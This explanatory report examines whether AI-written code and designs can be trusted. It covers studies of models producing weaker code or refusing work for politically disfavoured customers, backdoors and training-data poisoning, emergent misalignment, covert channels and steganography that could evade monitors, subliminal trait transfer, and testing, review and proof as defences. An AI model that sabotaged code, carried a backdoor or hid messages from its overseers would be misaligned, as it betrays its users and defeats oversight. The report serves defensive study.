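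Booz Allen says in its technical appendix that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score. That is about 200 per model, spread over many combinations of task and customer, although the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. DeepSeek's 5 percent could easily be noise, and even the 130 percent may be imprecise. The refusals could also distort the comparison, because if a model refused different tasks for different customers, the customers' averages would cover different tasks.

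Hirundo, which sells a service that removes unwanted behaviour from models, made the cleanest comparison of the three. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service for storing users' secrets, changing only the named customer. Hirundo built 190 apps for each main customer, ran them and attacked them with ready-made exploits, so the results did not depend on a grader's opinion.

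In Luria's headline result, an app for a US defence contractor was 19 percent more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. The absolute rates appear in anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

| Comparison | Relative increase | Absolute rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US against Chinese defence contractor | 19% | 70% against 59% |
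| Leaks secrets to other users: Hong Kong democracy group against neutral customer | 28% | Nearly half against about a third |
| Hackable, with an instruction to write secure code: US defence contractor against neutral customer | 27% | 74% against 59% |

The first row amounts to about 133 hackable apps versus 112. With samples of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point gap runs from about 1 to 21 points. The gap is also small compared with the baseline. If the gap is real, about 59 of every 70 hackable apps the US contractor received would have been hackable anyway.

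Hirundo picked this task because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks the company tried on a small scale. Picking the largest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

### Is it the customer's country?

Booz Allen's prompts differed in much more than nationality. In its longer prompts, the neutral one says only that the model is a senior software engineer. The American one describes classified work at a major defence contractor, lists military security standards and says that every program will undergo rigorous review. Any of those details might change the code a model writes. The short phrase behind the headline figures, "for a United States federal agency", still introduces a government as well as a country. Booz Allen also tested a prompt naming a Chinese government agency, which is the natural comparison, but for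 its headline figures it compared the American agency with a prompt that named no customer.

Hirundo avoided this problem by comparing two defence contractors, but its follow-up suggests that the type of customer also matters. After Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, all three gaps in the table lost statistical significance, though another comparison still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. According to anoni.net, Hirundo's interpretation is that the model was now responding to the type of organisation and no longer to its country.

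Almost any change to a prompt changes a model's output somewhat. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, examined 30.73 million programs that seven models wrote while playing people of different genders, occupations and countries. Country seemed to affect the style of the code most, but the typical difference between countries was no larger than chance would produce, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the labels among programs for the same task. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described 18 kinds of user to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B and found no consistent pattern in security flaws across more than 35,000 programs.

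Both studies show why researchers should compare the difference between two prompts with the differences that irrelevant prompts produce. CrowdStrike and Hirundo both included a football fan club as a harmless customer for this reason. Neither study contradicts the three companies' findings, because neither included a Chinese model and Eren and colleagues did not measure security.

How people access a model can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on political questions about China, and the one Amazon hosts lacked the other's slant. Booz Allen told Fox News that it had used the Chinese models online, so the host's settings could have contributed to its results. CrowdStrike and Hirundo ran the models directly, so a host's settings could not have contributed to theirs.

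Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, objected in the same article that real government employees would rarely tell a model whom they work for. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, thought the study credible and pointed out that coding agents pick up such information without anyone typing it, for example from a licence notice in an existing file that names the agency that owns the code. Heim is more convincing on this point, since agents now routinely read whole projects before they write anything. But he expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice.

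All three companies could benefit commercially from their findings. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen advises the US government on cybersecurity and wants it to ban Chinese models, and Hirundo offers the modified model as the remedy. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results and no response from the Qwen team.

### How refusal training could weaken code

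None of the three companies has shown that anyone intended this. Booz Allen found no backdoors and says it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo says its experiment cannot settle the question. In Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a webinar speaker compares the models to a builder who uses weaker mortar in a castle wall rather than adding a secret gate.

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained its model to comply. That training adjusts the same weights the model uses for programming. Training a model to avoid Falun Gong in political conversations may therefore teach it something broader, perhaps that Falun Gong is bad or that people who mention it deserve less help. When a programming request mentions Falun Gong, the model may then write worse code instead of refusing outright.

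CrowdStrike likens this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. It thinks the model is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code. Heim also finds deliberate training implausible and thinks the weaker code is probably a side effect of political training.

Several findings fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of programming requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, although its tests use political questions, not code. The most direct evidence is that the three gaps Hirundo had measured closed when it removed the political alignment. This evidence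 is weaker because Hirundo has a stake in the modified model.

Distraction could also play a part, though it can't be the whole explanation. Booz Allen's researchers say that when some models learned the customer was a US federal agency, they spent up to 150 lines of their written reasoning on what Chinese policy allowed and then produced worse code. Kimi K2.5 also cited Chinese rules in its reasoning, but its code got no worse. Qwen3-Coder's code got much worse, but Booz Allen could see little of its reasoning.

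The code itself also looks more like careless work than sabotage, because a saboteur would normally want the program to work so that the customer would install it. In CrowdStrike's main example, the program for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP. One of MiniMax's military programs tried to load six software packages that did not exist.

Whatever the cause, the employer's best protection is to test the developer model with the prompts and files it will be given in actual use, because a test with a neutral prompt could miss the problem.

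### Tampering on purpose

Someone could also train a model to treat people differently. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told Fortune (2025) that attackers might make a model less helpful to some users, or make it abandon its safety training when its input contains a certain sequence of words.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year, and then to write insecure code. According to Microsoft (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anthropic inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment showed that a backdoor could survive safety training, but not that any company's model had one.

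An attacker outside the AI company would have to insert the backdoor through training data. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control some percentage of that data, making large models harder to corrupt because they are trained on more text. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Anthropic describes training models of each size with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, 250 documents were enough to backdoor every size. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, that was 0.00016 percent of the training data.

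The backdoor only made the models respond to a trigger phrase with gibberish. Edwards (2025), in *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, quotes the researchers as cautioning that the result might not hold for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with backdoors. The largest of these models is also far smaller than the general models that now write most software. In a separate test on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already finished its main training, 50 to 90 malicious examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80 percent of the time.

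Corrupting a finished open-weight model is easier still, because an attacker can download it, train it a little more and publish the result. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that a security researcher did this training in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that she used ten malicious training examples. The experiment had one researcher and one target, so it shows that such an attack is affordable but not how often it would work.

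This route threatens an employer who downloads a model from a stranger much more than one who uses a model directly from the AI company that made it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft's security researchers, covers both corrupted models and corrupted training datasets for coding agents. Real cases have begun to appear. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The scan found five that attackers had rigged to infect users' computers, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had tampered with other parts of the files, not the weights, which makes the problem easier to find than a backdoor trained into the weights.

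### When clean data makes poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone mixes it with clean data. A company that checks each new batch by training a small test model on it and observing how the model behaves can therefore wrongly conclude that a poisoned batch is safe.

Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, only on examples of a model gaming the stated criteria of its tasks. Each example included an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. Under the same instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time, up from 4.3 percent before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under a normal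 instruction, the rate was only 4.5 percent, so a tester who never used the special instruction would not have noticed the increase.

The effect was larger in other experiments. Qwen3-8B learned to answer like someone from the nineteenth century when it saw a particular user's name, and adding clean data raised the rate at which it did so from 8.1 to 71.9 percent. The model also learned some behaviour from lists of numbers that showed no visible sign of that behaviour.

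Clarke and colleagues found the same thing in a very narrow system that only reads handwritten digits. They trained it on some digits that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. With the patch, the classifier misread those digits as 7, but it misread other digits as 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. That figure rose to 60.5 percent after they added thousands of clean, correctly labelled images. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made this mistake.

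Their explanation is that poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The trigger and the task always appear together, so the examples don't show which one goes with the odd behaviour, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task have neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so they show that the behaviour depends on the trigger. A simple statistical model reproduces the broad pattern, but it does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without clean examples.

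Edwards reports a more hopeful result from the 2025 research, where 50 to 100 good examples greatly weakened the gibberish backdoor and 2,000 practically removed it. But those examples contained the trigger and taught the model to ignore it, whereas the clean data in Clarke and colleagues' experiments did not. A company can write examples that contain the trigger only if it knows or guesses what it is.

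The language-model experiments used only small models that had already finished their main training, and none tested whether a model would write insecure code. The experiments are still relevant to the hospital that buys an X-ray classifier. Its auditors could train a test classifier on each supplier's images separately and find nothing wrong, but the classifier trained on all the images together could still have a backdoor, so they would need to test the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal which source an example came from, but have not tested whether this works.

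### One model, many programs

A flawed developer model can repeat its flaw in every program it writes, so the harm can spread beyond the single employer that a flawed payroll program would endanger. This changes the risk even when the average number of flawed programs stays the same.

Suppose 10,000 employers commission payroll software from different programmers, and each program independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a backdoor. On average, ten programs will have one, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that more than 20 will. Now suppose a single developer model writes all 10,000 programs, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone has trained it to put a backdoor in every payroll program. The expected number is still ten, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that no program has a backdoor and a 0.1 percent chance that all 10,000 do.

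In that bad case, whoever knows the trigger could use it against every employer on the same day. The bank's $50,000 limit would still protect each employer, but together they could lose $500 million. Repairs would also be harder than fixing one program with a known flaw, because every program the corrupted developer model wrote would be suspect, including programs whose owners never knew which model wrote them.

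Nobody could detect Hirundo's 11-point gap by examining one app, but a tester who had the model build about 300 apps for each customer would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An employer who needs one payroll program is unlikely to run that test, but an AI company or a government laboratory could run it once for everyone. They would have to think of the right customers to name, which is feasible when the triggers are political subjects that anyone could list, but not when the trigger is a secret phrase that only the attacker knows.

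## Can a general model pass hidden messages or traits through what it makes?

A general model can pass on hidden messages and traits, at least through text and training data. AI companies already put invisible marks in the text their models write, and researchers have made a model favour wolves by training it only on lists of numbers from another model that favoured them. People chose the mark or the trait in both cases, but a developer model with aims of its own might use the same methods. An artifact could carry the secret that someone needs to use a backdoor, or confidential data that the model saw while working.

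### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but the program might still give wrong results or pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results leave evidence, such as a payslip with the wrong total, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

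The program could leak data in several ways. It could save the data until the owner next used the program, or write it to a file the owner could open. It could encode data in its bill, which the owner gets a copy of. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, which another program on the same machine could observe. Lampson called the computer's workload a *covert channel*, because nobody intended it to carry information.

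His remedy starts by denying the program any memory between runs. Any other program it calls must either have the customer's trust or be under the same restrictions. The customer then controls whatever goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. Controlling the workload could be inefficient, since the operating system might have to slow the program down. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the amount. A bill in a rigid format might leak only a few bits, or tens of bits.

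A customer can therefore make leaks very small but can rarely be sure they have found every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. A developer model is harder to confine than the service Lampson described, because its legitimate output is a whole program.

### Messages in plain view

In 1984 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. They have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent, a technique called *steganography*.

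Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains where the prisoners could hide the plan. Their messages include extra bits that prove who sent them, and the prisoners can use some of those bits for the plan instead. With 20 bits of proof, a forger has about one chance in a million of faking a message. If ten of those bits carry the plan, the forger's chance rises to about one in a thousand. The warden may not notice, because detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

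Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave an exact definition of an undetectable message, which he had first presented in 1998. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender would send message x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide would send it. The difference between the two senders, added up over every possible message, is

*D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))*

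If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is zero and the warden can only guess, however powerful his computer is. Statistically undetectable backdoors in classifiers come close to meeting this standard.

When D is above zero, the warden has some evidence, but a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will still miss a hidden message at least 2⁻ᴰ of the time, which is 93 percent if D is 0.1. The evidence accumulates, so if the prisoners sent 1,000 independent messages like that, the best possible test would almost never miss. As with planted flaws, a developer model that hid messages often would be easier to catch, provided someone collected its programs and knew what programs without hidden messages looked like.

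That is difficult in practice. Cachin warned that the definition is only as good as its model of ordinary messages. An encrypted message can look exactly like random bits, so it would be perfectly hidden among them, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Nobody knows how likely an honest programmer is to write each possible payroll program, so neither the hider nor the inspector could calculate D. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) offers a measure designed for language models, which varies with the monitor's capability.

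### How much room a design offers

A designer who can choose among N equally acceptable versions can use that choice to convey up to log₂ N bits, so eight versions can convey up to three bits. A program with 1,000 places where either of two options would work equally well has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, so it can carry up to 1,000 bits. That is enough for 125 characters of ordinary text, or the 14-digit bank details of 21 employees.

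Real designs usually carry less information per choice. The sender and reader must both know which choices count and what they mean, and the options are rarely equally common. If honest programmers take one option 99 percent of the time, a sender who matches their habits can convey only about 0.08 bits per choice, or 81 bits in 1,000 choices.

Publicly announced watermarks show that a model's choices between acceptable options can carry information without spoiling the product. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic says it does the same for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that when several next words would be acceptable, the system slightly favours the ones a secret key picks out. A detector with the same key counts how often the favoured words appear.

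Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's method on two open-weight models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.78 and 0.82 for prose but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code. Code offers fewer acceptable next words, and 25 to 31 percent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

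Despite these results, code may still have room for a message. The samples were short, and a payroll program might run to thousands of lines. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) also reports that some tasks with little freedom from word to word still allow enough variety across whole answers to hold a watermark.

Outsiders can't tell what a watermark reveals, even when a company has announced that it uses one. Google's published method marks text as AI-written and carries no other message. But other methods can include an account number, and a company could identify customers by giving each one a different key. Anthropic says its watermark contains no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check this without an audit of its keys.

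### A reader and a way to act

A hidden message does nothing until someone or something decodes it. Narrow capability is an advantage here, because a payroll program made of arithmetic and tax tables can't interpret a message in its own source code. To make the program act on one, the developer model would have to add decoding instructions, which a reviewer could look for.

The reader of a hidden message would more likely be a person who knows the code, or another general model that reviews the program, maintains it or trains on it. Copies of the developer model might read such messages well because they share its training, but that doesn't guarantee they would agree on a code. *NEST* (2026) found that leading models could hide a signal in ordinary-looking text but failed when they also had to work through a problem covertly.

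The model that reads a hidden message must also be able to act on it. A reviewing model that can only comment on code could approve a bad program. A maintenance model with an administrator's password could do far more, but neither could get past the bank's $50,000 limit.

Permissions help much less if the message contains stolen data, because a criminal who obtains employees' bank details can use them elsewhere. The best protection is to keep such data away from the developer model. An employer can give the model invented staff records for testing the payroll program, and add the real ones after the model has finished.

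### Leaving fewer choices

An employer can reduce the room for hidden messages by fixing the format. Using an automatic formatter to lay out every program the same way takes almost no effort, and rules about names and structure remove more choices. But if such rules settled 900 of the 1,000 two-way choices, the remaining 100 bits could still hold two employees' bank details. To remove every choice, the employer would have to specify the program so completely that the developer model had nothing left to design.

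Limiting a designer's choices does more harm when those choices affect how well the product works. Requiring a payroll program to follow a standard structure does little harm, but allowing only one shape of pump might rule out the most efficient one.

A different model could also rewrite the program. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which paraphrasing greatly weakened text watermarks and translation removed them, so rewriting would probably disrupt many hidden messages too. But rewriting could introduce bugs, as the Bun rewrite did, and the second model would have free choices of its own.

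Narrow outputs limit how much a system can leak once it is in use. A classifier that answers only "tumour" or "no tumour" can leak at most one bit per X-ray through its answers. A system that writes a paragraph about each X-ray could leak much more, but the paragraph might help a radiologist spot a mistake. Restricting the output is an example of Lampson's compromise of limiting a leak without eliminating it, and the hospital has to decide whether the explanation is useful enough to justify a larger possible leak.

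### Traits that pass through data

One model can also influence another without a coded message. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher produced and that seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing whether a teacher model passes a trait to a student model trained on its output. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves an animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may name the teacher's, although it never saw the instruction. In one of the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight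 model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written reasoning, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, the teacher and student start with the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. This can give the student the teacher's other traits too. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between unrelated models, which suggested that a shared starting model might be necessary.

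*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it isn't, although it usually makes a large difference when the student learns from lists of numbers. The study used small Pythia models and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
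|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Starting from the same model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train smaller models. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

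The effect can be fragile. The Qwen student mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but only 12.9 percent of the time with no instructions. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so this probably depends on the model and the training settings. Both groups studied harmless preferences, such as favourite animals and trees, and results for more complex aims could differ.

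Reading the data does not protect against this, because each list looks like ordinary numbers. Analyzing how often each number appears may reveal more. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number tended to appear, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent survived in a second family of models. Auditors can also examine the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a method that used them to identify the trait of nearly every student. The same paper shows that a preference learned from numbers can affect pictures, because an image generator that used the student to interpret requests drew the student's preferred animal more often.

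The hospital's risk depends largely on how its classifier was built. If a developer model labels X-rays and the hospital trains a new classifier from scratch on the labelled images, the classifier doesn't share a starting model with the labeller. It also can't express a liking for wolves, although its labels could still be biased. A payroll assistant is at greater risk if a company makes it by training a small language model on a larger one's answers. Only its task is narrow, and it could inherit traits that have nothing to do with payroll.

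Traits don't necessarily grow stronger as one model trains the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes an experiment in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which might alert someone to the change.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike compared with DeepSeek's weaker code, starts with training on data that openly show bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025),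 training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would give people unsafe code without telling them.

Later work has confirmed the effect in several models, but its strength varies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its misalignment score by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general test. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen3-32B showed no effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. Training on bad advice about health, law or personal finance also causes the effect, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found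 that subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Mixing in good data can hide the problem, as with Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when they asked it to answer in a format that resembled the code. They also found that insecure code written for teaching, which had seemed harmless, caused misalignment when the test questions resembled the training requests.

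Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

These findings are a problem for anyone who makes a narrow product by training a general model further on one job, because the training may change how the model behaves at everything else it can still do. An AI company could also cause harm by accident if it trained a new model on insecure code written by an older one. The effect might be weaker in that case, because real code is mixed, while Betley and colleagues' examples were consistently insecure. But Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment with only 5 percent insecure code.

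### Chips, molecules and machines

There is much less evidence for physical designs, and the best of it is about marks that people designed openly. Heider and Barnekow (2008), in *DNA watermarks*, put an identifying mark in a yeast gene and found that the gene worked as before. Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *SynthID Bio*, introduced Google DeepMind's watermarks for AI-designed proteins. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*, reports DeepMind's claim that the marked proteins performed as well as unmarked ones in laboratory tests on three targets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls the system a proof of concept.

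A protein design can also carry a longer message. In *MARCO*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) put 64-bit marks in structures from six protein-design models and recovered more than 95 percent of the bits. Longer marks distorted the proteins more and were easier to damage. When the team trained other models on marked structures, those models' designs also carried the mark. The tests used only computer models of proteins, so they don't show whether the marks would survive in real molecules or whether those molecules would still work.

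The idea that a general model could hide messages of its own in a chip, a molecule or a machine is still conjecture. The capacity formula applies to any design with several equally good versions, and a chip layout has an enormous number of them. But someone would have to know how to decode the message, and it would have to survive manufacture unless the reader had the design file. A trait could spread through the drawing of a pump only if someone used that drawing to train another model, because the pump itself can't learn.

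## What can testing, review and proof establish about an AI-made system?

Testing can show that a program seldom fails in ordinary use, and a proof can show that it never breaks a stated rule. Code review and independent rebuilding give a level of assurance between these two. Narrowing the task makes most of these checks easier, but it helps least with trained models such as the hospital's X-ray classifier, because nobody can state exactly what a tumour looks like.

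### Testing

Suppose an employer runs a new payroll program on n timesheets, picked at random from the kind it will process, and every payslip is correct. If the program failed on a share p of such timesheets, the chance of n correct results in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, the employer sets this chance to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

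After 3,000 tests without an error, the employer can be 95 percent confident that the program gets fewer than one timesheet in 1,000 wrong. After a million, that upper limit falls to three in a million.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that goes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. That "probably" is fairly weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without one. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

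Random tests are good at finding common errors but nearly useless against a trigger that someone chose to be rare.

| Share of inputs that set off the flaw | Chance that a million random tests find it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | About 5 in 10¹⁴ |

At a million tests per second, an employer would need about 400,000 years for an even chance of finding the last flaw. The 3/n limit still holds for such a program, since random timesheets almost never make it fail. But whoever planted the backdoor will deliberately submit a timesheet that triggers it, and the program will fail every time.

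The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the program behaves the same way in both. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they were being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so even the results of a million miles of honest testing can go out of date.

Testers can do better than trying random inputs. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a model that fuzzed zlib, a widely used compression library. The model wrote test programs for a dozen entry points to the library and turned on optional code that the normal version leaves out. Its most successful test found bugs in states that arise only when the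 operating system cannot take data fast enough.

Testers who have the source code can also record which lines have run. Any line that has never run after a million payroll tests needs an explanation, because a backdoor that has never activated may well be among those lines. In a 5,000-line program, someone could check every one of them. This method doesn't catch a flaw in a line that always runs, and it doesn't work on an X-ray classifier, where most of the weights contribute to every answer.

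### Review by people and models

A reviewer can find a rare trigger by reading the code that checks for it, but large programs take a long time to read. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 25 hours to read a 5,000-line payroll program and about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read the million lines in the Bun rewrite.

Reviewers may also not read the code carefully. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers trusted AI-written code too much, skipped critical review, and rated the code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. An estimate of the chance that review misses a flaw should therefore include the chance that nobody reviewed the code critically.

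A dishonest programmer can also write code that misleads a careful reader. Programmers have held competitions for this, such as the Underhanded C Contest. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that simple measures would counter many of the published examples. Reviewers can automatically reformat all code, so that odd spacing hides nothing, and forbid expressions that people often misread. A company could apply both rules to a developer model's code with almost no effort.

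Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of flaws would both miss only 1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but 6 percent if the second missed 60 percent of the flaws that got past the first.

Such overlap is common. Wheeler recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different developers write programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test inputs. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. Wheeler suggests that some parts of a specification may be hard for everyone.

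General models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, all six models failed on 252 of the 450 tasks, compared with the roughly 107 expected if their failures had been independent. The models were writing code, not reviewing it, but a model that fails to restrict which files a program can open may also miss the same omission in someone else's code.

A different kind of reviewer is therefore likely to add more than another copy of the same model would. For a narrow program such as one that runs payroll, the reviewer could be a payroll clerk with a list of rules. A clerk who can't read code could ask a programmer to point to the lines that enforce each rule and explain any lines left over.

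### Rebuilding a program independently

Reviewing source code can't catch a flaw that exists only in the machine code, like the one Thompson's altered compiler added. Wheeler worked out a remedy called *diverse double-compiling*, which Henry Spencer had briefly suggested in 1998.

The method needs a second compiler unrelated to the suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's maker claims to have built it by having it compile its own source code. The tester first compiles that source with the second compiler, which produces a new version of the suspect compiler. Its machine code will look different, but it should behave as the source specifies. The tester then compiles the same source again with this new version.

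If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the final result should be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit, because two compilers that behave identically should turn the same source into the same machine code. If the suspect compiler contains something that its source does not, the final result will differ from the suspect compiler. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one corrupted on purpose.

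The proof assumes that neither the second compiler nor the computer it runs on will tamper with this particular job. The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, but it must interpret the programming language as the source requires. The suspect compiler must be designed to give the same output for the same input. Wheeler counts age as one way for compilers to be diverse. This could become useful if general models help write most new compilers, because a compiler from 2010 can't contain anything that a 2026 model put there.

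Exact matches can be hard to get. Wheeler had trouble reproducing the version of GCC that came with Fedora Linux, even with help from the company behind Fedora, because distributors don't always record how they built their programs.

A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If a developer model wrote a backdoor into the payroll program's source, every faithful rebuild will contain it. So someone still has to review the source, which is easier when the program is small.

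A hospital could do something similar by retraining its X-ray classifier on its own computers. It could use the new weights, so they wouldn't need to match the old ones. The hospital should choose the random numbers for training itself, since the 2022 proof of undetectable backdoors showed that a dishonest trainer can use them to hide a backdoor. It could afford to retrain a small classifier, but not a frontier language model. If someone tampered with the training images, however, the new classifier could learn the same backdoor.

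### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Formal verification covers every possible input, including a single input out of 2⁶⁴ that testing would almost certainly miss. For example, an employer could ask for a proof that the payroll program pays only people on the staff list, whatever timesheets it receives. A backdoor that pays anyone else would make that claim false, so a sound checker would reject any attempted proof.

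Lean, a popular tool for this, is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain why it suits work by AI. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so people need to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. A correct kernel will reject every bad proof, however many a careless or misaligned developer model submits.

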